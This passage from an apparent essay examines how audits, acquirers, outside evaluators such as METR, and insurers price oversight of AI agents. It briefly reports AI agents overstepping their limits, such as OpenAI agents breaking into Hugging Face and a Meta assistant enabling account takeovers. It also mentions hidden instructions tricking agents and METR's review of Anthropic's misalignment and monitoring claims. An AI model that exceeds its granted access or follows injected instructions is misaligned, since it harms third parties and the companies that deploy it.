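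Such an exclusion could also take away cover that the buyer thought it had. WTW (2026), an insurance broker, finds that three kinds of breach dominate warranty claims: problems with major contracts and customers, errors in financial statements, and violations of the law. An AI agent could cause any of them. If an agent overcharged the target's largest customer, the buyer would have an ordinary claim about a contract, but the insurer might refuse to pay because AI had caused the loss. Fasken advises buyers to check how the policy defines AI, since a loose definition could extend the exclusion to ordinary software.

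### Whether acquirers see more than shareholders

Acquirers are better placed than shareholders to find a deficiency in AI oversight. A shareholder might read only that a company's AI systems "may be flawed", while an acquirer can ask for a list of the company's agents, check what each one has access to, read the incident log, and make the seller pay if the answers are false. An acquirer also has more reason to look, because it will own the whole company and can't dilute the loss across many holdings as a diversified shareholder can.

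Many acquirers will not make good use of this access. A practitioner interviewed in Financier Worldwide's *Managing transactional risk* said that buyers' inspections were generally thorough on the core risks but had gaps on AI governance. A buyer in a competitive auction may have to accept whatever information the seller offers. And a buyer has no more financial reason than a shareholder to lower its offer because of harm to people who will never sue.

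Sales are also rare. Suppose a $200 million company has a 5% chance of being sold in any year, and a buyer would find a serious deficiency half the time and take 7% off the price. The deficiency then costs the owners an expected $350,000 a year, or $7 million if they are certain to sell next year. The incentive to fix it is therefore strongest just before a sale, and owners could let agents run with little supervision for years and put the records in order when they decide to sell. The largest AI developers hardly have this incentive, because almost nobody could afford to buy a company worth $1.5 trillion.

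What an acquirer learns also tends to stay private. An adverse audit opinion informs every lender and shareholder at once, whereas a buyer that finds an unsupervised agent is usually bound by a confidentiality agreement. The next bidder has to find the problem again if the buyer withdraws, and investors in the combined company may not hear of it even if the deal goes ahead. Even for financial controls, managers can temporarily leave a newly acquired business out of their Section 404 assessment. *Costs and benefits of internal control audits* (Kravet, McVay and Weber, 2018) found that managers were more likely to do this when they expected compliance to be expensive. The excluded acquisitions later produced lower returns for investors, according to a summary of the study in Audit Analytics' *How to Predict Which Acquisitions Will Fail and Generate Negative Stock Returns*.

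## Audit fees and the market for AI assurance

Auditors inspect a company's controls over financial reporting every year and charge more when those controls are weak. In the early 2000s, US companies with control deficiencies paid about a third more for audits than similar companies without them. Poor oversight of AI agents can already raise audit fees, because failing to properly supervise an agent that pays bills or prepares financial figures can be a material weakness. For agents that don't affect the accounts, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to hire an outside examiner. METR has examined Anthropic's safety claims several times, but investors could not use its conclusions to compare Anthropic with a competitor.

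### Why weak controls raise the fee

Auditors decide how much testing to do with the help of the audit risk model:

*audit risk* = *inherent risk* × *control risk* × *detection risk*.

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk, the only one of the three the auditor can change, is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

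Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 4%, and inherent risk is 80%. If the company's controls miss a quarter of errors, the auditor's tests can miss up to 20% of them. If the controls miss everything, the tests can miss only 5%. Now suppose 2% of invoices are wrong, and the auditor needs to find at least one of them. A sample of *n* invoices contains no wrong ones with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the auditor needs to check 80 invoices if the controls miss a quarter of errors and 149 if they miss everything.

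Hogan and Wilkins (2008) point out in *Evidence on the Audit Risk Model* that a company with weak controls can still publish reliable accounts. The auditor makes up for the weak controls by testing more, and the company pays for the extra work.

The auditor may also charge for legal risk, since shareholders can sue if it misses something. For example, an audit might take 2,000 hours at $150 an hour, or $300,000. If a weakness adds 500 hours of testing and the auditor wants another $25,000 for the risk of a lawsuit, the fee rises to $400,000. The extra hours make the company's accounts more reliable, but the $25,000 only compensates the auditor for the risk that remains.

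Most researchers see only the total audit fee, but Bae, Choi and colleagues also had data on hours. They found that auditors worked longer when a company's controls were poor and also charged a premium beyond the extra hours. The premium appeared when the control weaknesses were severe and when the company's other governance was poor, so auditors seem to have charged for legal risk mainly where they had little else to rely on.

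### How much more companies paid

Hogan and Wilkins compared 284 companies that disclosed control deficiencies between November 2003 and November 2004 with 6,451 others in the same industries. They used the audit fee for the financial year before each disclosure to exclude the cost of documenting and repairing the deficiency. They assumed that the deficiency already existed that year, which is plausible because many of the companies said their auditors had found it during the previous audit.

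After allowing for size, complexity, profitability and other influences, the predicted audit fee for an average company was $293,746 without a deficiency and $394,538 with one, a difference of 34%. The estimates imply a surcharge of about 41% for material weaknesses and 23% for less serious deficiencies. Auditors apparently charged more for the less serious deficiencies even though shareholders barely reacted to them.

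New auditors charged the largest premiums for deficiencies. Companies normally get a discount in their first two years with an audit firm. But among companies with a new auditor, those with deficiencies paid about 59% more than those without, compared with 24% more among companies with a longer-standing auditor. The gap was wider still for former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Their predicted fee was about $486,000 with deficiencies and about $282,000 without. Their new auditors may have worried about inheriting somebody else's mistakes. Anyone examining a company's AI oversight for the first time will be in a similar position, so the first examination will probably be the most expensive.

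Raghunandan and Rama (2006) looked at material weaknesses disclosed after the financial year 2004, when auditors had to test controls for the first time. Companies with weaknesses paid higher fees that year but had not in 2003. The 2003 result seems to contradict Hogan and Wilkins. One explanation is that auditors can only charge for weaknesses they know about. Auditors of many companies in Hogan and Wilkins' sample had already spotted the problem, whereas some of the weaknesses in the 2004 reports were found only because Section 404 made auditors look. If so, auditors will not charge for a badly supervised AI agent until somebody makes them examine it or it causes trouble.

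The studies also disagree about whether the kind of weakness matters. Raghunandan and Rama found that company-wide weaknesses raised fees no more than narrow ones. *Internal Control Quality and Audit Pricing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Hoitash, Hoitash and Bedard, 2008) used a broad sample of larger listed companies and found that fees did vary with the severity and nature of the problem. It also found that auditors made a smaller relative fee adjustment for weak controls under Section 404 than under Section 302. Section 404 made auditors test every company's controls, which raised fees for well-run companies too.

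That general increase was large. Testing under Section 404(b) accounted for 30% of the rise in audit fees between 2000 and 2016, according to research co-written by Baishan. A compulsory audit of AI oversight would probably also raise fees substantially for companies in general, so the difference in fees between careful and careless companies could be small compared with what both would pay.

A lasting surcharge would weaken the incentive to fix a problem, but none of the three early studies followed companies after they repaired their controls. Auditors have reason to lower their fees slowly, because a new control has to run for a while before anyone can test it. Chen and colleagues found that lenders were slow to ease loan terms after auditors returned to clean opinions.

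An auditor that dislikes the risk can also resign. This is a harsher penalty than a higher fee, because the company has to announce the resignation and find a replacement. *Managing risk in a poor economy* (Bagley, Dorminey et al., 2016) found that when the economy was weak, auditors were less likely to resign over an adverse opinion on controls and charged smaller risk premiums. When an auditor did resign, the state of the economy made no difference to the fee its successor charged. Auditors presumably tolerate more risk when clients are scarce. A large AI developer would be a valuable client in any economy, so its auditor might tolerate a lot of risk to keep it.

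### AI agents as part of the accounts

An AI agent that posts entries, approves payments or prepares figures is part of a company's financial controls, and the auditor can examine it without a special rule on AI. Most large US companies assess their controls against a framework published by COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. The framework has five components: the control environment (roughly, whether managers take controls seriously), risk assessment, control activities such as approvals, information and communication, and monitoring. A company can have a material weakness in any of them.

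Material weaknesses in internal control can involve more than bookkeeping. On December 4, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed material weaknesses because senior managers had not reported personal relationships as its policies required (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). Staff had also failed to pass earlier internal reports to the right people, and the policy did not specify when they had to. Nvidia said these failures could allow a material misstatement, and it delayed its quarterly report. Its shares fell 7.8% that day before the announcement and a little over 1% afterwards.

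None of this was about AI oversight, but the second failure resembles the one at OpenAI, where early warnings never reached the managers who needed them. If OpenAI had been a listed company and the agents had been closing its books, its auditor might well have called that failure a material weakness.

Investors reading about such a weakness might not realise that an agent was involved. A company can truthfully describe an agent with too many permissions as a user access problem, and an untested new model as a software change problem. The rise in IT weaknesses that KPMG reported could therefore include some that involve AI agents, and a search of company filings for the word "AI" would miss them.

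Agents are also harder to audit than ordinary software. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control can often rely on that test in later years, as long as the program has not changed and the controls over changes to it still work. This is reasonable for a program that rejects every invoice over $10,000, but an AI agent may accept an invoice one day and reject an identical one the next, and its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. The auditor therefore has to sample the agent's decisions, much as it would sample a clerk's. If it checks 60 decisions and finds no errors, it can only be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. At a company that handles 60,000 invoices a year, that still allows nearly 3,000 mistakes. A company could therefore pay more for its audit after replacing clerks or simple software with agents,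 even if it supervises the agents well.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent receives about 5,000 invoices a month, worth $30 million in total. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and releases the payment if all three agree. The agent can also update a supplier's account details when the supplier writes to say it has changed banks. Nobody checks these updates. The company's auditor considers an error of $4 million or more material.

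The auditor might work through the problem as follows:

1. It considers what could go wrong. A fraudster could pose as a real supplier and send the agent new bank details. The invoices would be genuine and the ledger would show them as paid, but the money would go to the fraudster.
2. It follows an invoice from arrival to payment and finds that the agent can both change who gets the money and release it. Accountants have long refused to give one employee both powers. The control is missing, so the deficiency is one of design, and testing more payments would not help.
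3. It looks for other controls that would catch the fraud. The finance director approves payments over $50,000, but most are far smaller. Staff reconcile the bank account every month, but a diverted payment matches the ledger. The real supplier would eventually complain, though perhaps not for 60 days.
4. It estimates the possible damage. The largest supplier receives $2.5 million a month in small payments, so the company could lose $5 million before anyone complained.
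5. It concludes that there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, since this kind of fraud is common and the company might carry the loss in its accounts as a paid bill. If the gap is still there at the end of the year, the company has a material weakness and the auditor has to issue an adverse opinion.

The auditor would reach this conclusion even if the agent had never sent a payment to the wrong account. But if an employee checked every change of bank details against the supplier's records each Friday, the company could lose only about $600,000 before anyone noticed, and the auditor would probably call the gap a significant deficiency at most. The company would not then have to tell investors about it.

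The company can close the gap cheaply by removing the agent's permission to change bank details and having an employee confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number already on file. If Hogan and Wilkins' 41% surcharge for material weaknesses still applied, a company with a $1 million audit fee would pay an extra $410,000 a year for leaving the gap open, which is more than it would cost to employ somebody to make the calls. But the company can't wait until the last week of December, because the auditor needs cases to test. If the company handles 20 bank changes a month and starts the new check in November, the auditor will have only about 40 cases by the end of the year.

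The auditor would have more trouble if the agent ran on another company's system, because the auditor would then need evidence about that company's controls over its models and software. Auditors usually get this evidence from a report by the supplier's own auditor.

### Assurance for other agents

Audit fees don't cover most of the agents that worry people. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't involved in OpenAI's financial reporting, and the Meta assistant that let attackers take over Instagram accounts wasn't involved in Meta's. A company's financial auditor has no duty to test such agents and doesn't charge for them, so the company pays for an examination only if it wants one.

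AI assurance providers seem to have plenty to examine. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 99% of organisations using AI agents reported incidents or near misses, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026). Fewer than half of chief executives said they could shut an agent down immediately if something went wrong. EY sells assurance, so it benefits if companies find these figures alarming, and "near misses" could include many trivial mistakes. The answer about shutting agents down is more informative, because chief executives have no obvious reason to understate their control.

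A company that wants to reassure outsiders can choose from several products:

| Product | What the examiner checks | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, named responsibilities and risk assessments | The company |
| SOC 1 report | A supplier's controls that affect its customers' accounts | The supplier |
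| SOC 2 report | A supplier's controls over security and, if it chooses, over matters such as privacy and reliable processing | The supplier |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Safeguards for AI agents, along with tests of how an agent behaves | The company |
| Independent evaluation | A developer's models, or its argument that they are safe | Varies; METR accepts no cash |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, similar to the standards companies use for quality or environmental management. An accredited certifier checks that the company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews its own performance. The certificate is decent evidence that somebody is in charge. However, it covers only the parts of the business that the company put forward, and a company with an orderly process for approving AI agents could still approve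 one with too much access.

Accounting firms issue system and organization controls (SOC) reports. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. In the invoice example, the manufacturer's auditor would want a Type 2 SOC 1 report on the agent's supplier. A Type 2 report is the closest product to an audit of financial controls, since the examiner tests whether the controls worked and lists any exceptions. But companies normally show SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports only to customers and their auditors, often under a confidentiality agreement. A supplier's shareholders may therefore never hear about a bad report, even though customers can refuse to buy because of it.

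The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, introduced AIUC-1 in 2025 specifically for agents, and combines it with insurance. The examiner tries to make the agent misbehave, which reveals more about the agent than a review of policies would. As with any examination of an agent, the examiner has to repeat the tests when the agent's model changes.

In most of these arrangements, the company chooses and pays its own examiner. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they face independence rules, government inspections and lawsuits. An examiner of AI companies that certifies too easily mostly risks its reputation, and customers who need a certificate only to satisfy a purchasing department may not mind lax standards.

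### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic go much further than a certificate. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its models, covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report raised Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that automatically filter out dangerous uses. This is about as clear an oversight deficiency as any company has published, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily three months before its shares began trading.

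Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its misalignment rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without Anthropic knowing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but no auditing standard would count a review by Anthropic's own model as independent.

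METR reviewed these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which came out on October 20. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

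Some readers of Anthropic's internal version of the report thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal version contained examples that the public version left out. An investor who relied on the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, which is the part of the report most relevant to AI oversight.

A financial auditor who reached similar conclusions would issue two opinions, a clean one on the accounts and an adverse one on the controls. The accounts can be right this year even though the controls would have missed an error, just as catastrophe can be unlikely this year even though the monitoring might miss a dangerous model. For someone valuing the company, the adverse finding matters more for the future, because the next model will be more capable and the protection METR relied on will be weaker.

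METR had reached a similarly divided judgment in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI could take over research and speed it up dangerously. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic was expected to revise the public report afterwards, so the review was useful to readers apart from its conclusion.

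By November, METR had much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At that speed, an investor learns less from an opinion on July's models when it comes out in the autumn.

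METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and roughly what they covered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

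### How METR's review differs from an audit opinion

| | Auditor's opinion on financial controls | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | One definition of a material weakness for all companies | Anthropic's own claims, and METR's judgement of the argument for them |
| Independence | The client pays, but the law bars the auditor from owning its shares and restricts other work | METR takes no cash from AI companies, but accepts free use of their models |
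| Access | Everything the auditor needs, or it gives no opinion | Anthropic's internal risk report |
| Publication | The company must publish the opinion as written | Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither |
| Liability | Shareholders can sue, and the PCAOB can fine or ban the auditor | No comparable legal exposure to shareholders |

The lack of common criteria limits what investors can do with METR's conclusions. A bank that sees an adverse audit opinion knows that the borrower failed a test that most other companies passed. METR concluded that Anthropic's risk was low, but the bank cannot use that conclusion to judge whether Anthropic oversees its agents better than OpenAI does, because METR assessed Anthropic's argument rather than applying the same test to both companies. The review appeared six days before Anthropic's prospectus, so investors could have used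 it to value the company, but they had no similar review of a competitor to compare it with.

METR now has more access than it had for that review. On October 15, too late for Jurkovic and colleagues to consider, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team similar access to its systems to that of an employee. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company wants from evaluators, including that they hold no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

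In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to stand aside. METR also accepts free tokens (units of model use) worth a lot of money, and some of its funding comes, through an intermediary, from a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time.

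Most of these points are fair, but Gyges gives no example of METR softening a conclusion, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. Legal independence doesn't guarantee frank conclusions either, since auditors had given clean opinions on controls to most of the companies in Rice and Weber's study.

A developer's power to end the arrangement is the more serious problem for investors. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it and hire another, which will probably charge more if the company's controls are weak. A developer that stopped inviting METR would attract some criticism but would not have to replace it. The companies with the worst oversight can decline to be examined, so investors will mostly get outside opinions on developers that expected to do reasonably well.

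A lender can rely on a financial auditor's opinion without repeating the work partly because the auditor can be held liable for a great deal of money if it wrongly approves a company's controls. METR risks its reputation, which is valuable to a small research organisation, but losing it wouldn't compensate a lender. An evaluator that accepted legal liability would need to charge for it, as financial auditors do, and might become much more careful about offering a "best guess".

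### What Congress might require

In the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the White House, Anthropic and other companies have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Several proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, compares the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

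Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators under it might still lack the common criteria that make audit opinions comparable. Anthropic has circulated a draft that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes as a variation on that bill, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Investors would notice a refusal immediately, because the developer couldn't earn anything from the model.

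The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would give evaluators the access they need and stop developers from declining to be examined. But the evaluators need not tell investors what they find. US bank examiners work inside the largest banks, and their ratings are confidential, so a bank's shareholders learn of a bad rating only indirectly, for example when the regulator restricts the bank's business. If AI evaluators worked under the same rules, a developer might fix its oversight because a regulator told it to, without its share price or loan terms ever reflecting the problem.

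The same draft would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This liability could affect prices more than the evaluators would, because shareholders would have to pay for harm like the damage at Hugging Face. A developer facing such lawsuits might also want an independent report to show it had been careful.

All three proposals target companies that develop the most advanced models. A retailer whose AI customer-service agent can reset passwords would still decide whether to have the agent examined.

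## Insurers and the losses they exclude

Lenders and shareholders have little reason to ask how a company supervises its AI agents unless its insurance excludes the damage the agents do. Since mid-2025, US insurers have filed exclusions for generative AI in almost every state. A few specialists now sell cover for AI, but none appears to have published how much a customer saves by supervising its agents well. Cyber insurers struggled for years to charge customers more for poor security. AI insurers will probably find it harder to charge more for poor supervision, because many of their customers rely on the same few models and could all have an accident at once.

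### How an exclusion affects lenders and shareholders

Suppose a medical supplier owes $100 million, earns $30 million a year, and has promised its bank to keep its debt below four times its earnings. Its AI agent ships the wrong equipment to hundreds of clinics, and the claims come to $12 million. If the supplier's insurance covers everything above the first $500,000, earnings fall to $29.5 million and the debt is 3.4 times earnings. If the policy excludes losses caused by AI, earnings fall to $18 million and the debt is 5.6 times earnings, which breaches the loan contract unless it lets the supplier ignore one-off losses. A bank that knew about the exclusion would want information about the agent before lending.

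If insurers charged careless companies higher premiums, lenders and shareholders could leave much of the checking to the insurers. But if careful and careless companies pay the same premium, insurance makes carelessness cheaper. Liability insurance pays only what the company legally owes, which is one reason Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call insurance a complement to clear liability law rather than a replacement for it.

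Exclusions should therefore make investors care more about oversight, provided investors know about them. Companies rarely publish their insurance policies, and many don't realise what cover they have lost, according to Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers.

### What the ISO forms exclude

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so an accident involving AI was usually treated like any other. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?* The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most US general liability insurers base their policies. General liability insurance pays when a business injures people, damages their property, or harms them in certain other ways, such as by defaming them. In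 January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions:

| Form | Losses excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, ISO defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", including text and code. Almost any agent built on a language model fits that definition. A model that only scores payments for fraud probably doesn't, though a lawyer could argue that a score is a response.

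The words "arising out of" are also broad. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim. The forms also apply regardless of oversight, so a builder whose engineer checked every figure loses the same cover as one who checked nothing.

These forms matter less for AI agents than for chatbots or design software. The standard general liability policy does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it would probably not have covered the theft of Hugging Face's data even without an AI exclusion. When an agent leaks files or deletes a customer's records, the company is more likely to claim on its cyber or professional insurance. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, thinks existing cyber and professional policies may still cover several sorts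 of AI loss. But many policies still don't mention AI, which a think tank warns could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026).

### How widely insurers have adopted them

The best count of the exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched insurers' filings with state regulators. By July 31, 2026, it had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

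These are records of filings by state, not policies. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 of them, while one record could apply to thousands of customers or to none. The count therefore doesn't establish the claim in the title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, though the claim may well be right. The article names W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as large insurers that had filed ISO's exclusions or their own versions by April.

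Insurers often file forms to have the option of using them later. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that they may then apply a form only to customers they consider risky. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hesitate because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive.

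If insurers apply the exclusions selectively, a company with good oversight might keep its cover. That would reward oversight, and an examiner's report could help the company qualify. Speakers at a webinar summarised by Big “I” predicted that insurers would eventually restore cover for AI use that customers disclose and that an outsider can audit.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which start paying when another policy reaches its limit. Companies may therefore first lose cover for their largest losses, which are the most likely to threaten their ability to repay loans.

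### Exclusions for directors

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders or others sue managers over how they ran a company. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, professional and fiduciary liability insurance. The exclusion is far broader than those in the ISO forms. Insurance Journal reports that it applies to claims over the use and development of AI, a company's AI policies and procedures, and breaches of any legal duty concerning AI. It would almost certainly exclude a lawsuit accusing directors of failing to supervise the company's AI agents.

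An insurance exclusion could give directors a personal reason to want better oversight. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, generally doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for settling a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf, and lawsuits over poor oversight usually take that form. Without insurance, the directors would have to pay the settlement themselves. Courts seldom hold directors liable for poor oversight, but a director facing even a small chance of paying millions might be willing to spend the company's money on an independent examination.

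It is unclear how many D&O insurers have followed Berkley. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies. McMullin expects insurers to expand them most aggressively in professional and D&O insurance, where many of the AI lawsuits she sees would lead to claims.

### Policies written for AI

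Some insurers have started selling the cover that others are removing. Testudo, an agency that sells insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI. According to Big “I”, it covers customers' financial losses from AI errors, as well as injury, property damage, copyright infringement and leaks of protected data. It does not cover AI developers or companies that customise a model to build their own product.

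Testudo also promised not to subject customers to long, intrusive audits. This is understandable, because a policy that costs $10,000 a year can't pay for a $50,000 audit. But without an audit, Testudo may not find out whether a customer's agents have more access than they need.

Other insurers tie cover more closely to testing. Armilla, another Lloyd's agency, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that it would assess a model and then pay for losses if its performance deteriorated. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This gives both sides a measurable standard, but an agent can remain as accurate as before while having access to accounts it shouldn't.

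AIUC, the start-up that combines insurance with its AIUC-1 certificate, has raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Neely thinks "the premium becomes the audit" and that companies won't be able to deploy agents they can't insure. The premium could become an audit if AIUC's tests determine what customers pay. The claim about deployment seems wrong, since companies already run agents without knowing whether their insurance covers the agents.

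Cowbell launched a policy for small companies' AI agents in November 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). CFC has added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property insurance (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). The broker Lockton warned that pricing could change as human safeguards on agents become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). That would charge companies for weaker oversight, though it might apply to every company that uses agents, however carefully it supervises them.

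### What cyber insurance achieved

About twenty years ago, insurers discovered that ordinary policies might cover hacking losses they had never priced. They began excluding those losses and selling separate cyber insurance. Many people hoped this would also improve security, because insurers would inspect their customers and charge the careless ones more.

For a long time, the price of cyber insurance mostly didn't reflect how good the customer's security was. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues, examined policies, questionnaires and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate. Others adjusted it for the customer's revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones also used answers about particular security measures. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a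 British think tank, concluded in 2021 that insurers lacked reliable data on cyber risk and had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. This was partly because of competition, since an insurer that asked difficult questions could lose the customer to one that didn't.

After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised premiums and often refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Insurers learned to require this control only after paying many claims, and many companies then adopted it to keep their cover.

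In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared the questionnaires with claims and found that companies that systematically removed insecure settings from their systems were almost six times less likely to have an incident. These companies probably do many other things right, so the settings may not explain the whole difference, but an insurer can charge them less without knowing the cause.

Insurers still have to find out whether the answers are true. In 2022, Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said the authentication protected only the firewall, not the servers. The company agreed to give up the policy. A false answer about an AI agent's permissions could be just as hard to spot before an accident. Many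 cyber insurers scan a company's website from outside to look for weaknesses, but they can't check an agent's permissions that way.

Cyber insurers can't simply reuse their old questions, either. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company would benefit if insurers believed this, but the claim is plausible for many accidents involving agents. Multi-factor authentication, for example, doesn't stop an agent from misusing access that a business deliberately gave it.

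### What insurers would need to know

To charge companies more for poor oversight, an insurer needs records of which companies had losses and how well they supervised their AI. Suppose good oversight halves the chance of a claim from 2% a year to 1%. The insurer would need a year's data on about 2,300 well-supervised companies and as many badly supervised ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It could follow fewer companies for longer, but many of them would have changed models several times by then.

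The records would also have to identify the cause of each loss. Under silent policies, insurers may have recorded AI accidents as ordinary professional errors or data breaches. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, an article in an insurance newsletter, points out that claims are hard to investigate if the company has not kept its logs, prompts, or a record of the model version it used. An insurer could require customers to keep these records as a condition of cover, which would help it price the next policy even if it couldn't price the first one accurately.

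Like a lender, an insurer could require an independent report on the controls that limit what AI agents can do. A smaller company might only have to show the insurer a list of its agents and their permissions. The insurer would learn more from either than from asking whether the company has an AI policy.

### Why shared models make losses correlated

Insurance works best when customers have their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer doesn't need much spare capital.

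Companies that use the same AI model don't have independent accidents. A hidden instruction that tricks one company's agent may trick thousands of others, and a supplier can introduce a fault into all of them with one update. Ordinary software carries the same risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day.

Now suppose that half of each customer's risk comes from a model they all share. Every year there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in the model costs each of the 10,000 customers $1 million. The insurer still expects to pay about $100 million a year, but in one year out of 200 it would owe $10 billion. If it kept that much capital available and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for the risk, the capital would cost $500 million a year. Each customer would pay about $60,000 a year, of which only $10,000 would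 cover expected claims.

Some kinds of oversight would then save the insurer much more than others. If a customer halved its risk of accidents unrelated to the shared flaw, the insurer would save only $2,500 a year. If the customer instead restricted its agents' permissions so that the shared flaw could cost at most $200,000 rather than $1 million, the insurer would save about $44,000 a year. An insurer that priced AI risk properly would therefore care most about how much damage an agent can do when its model fails.

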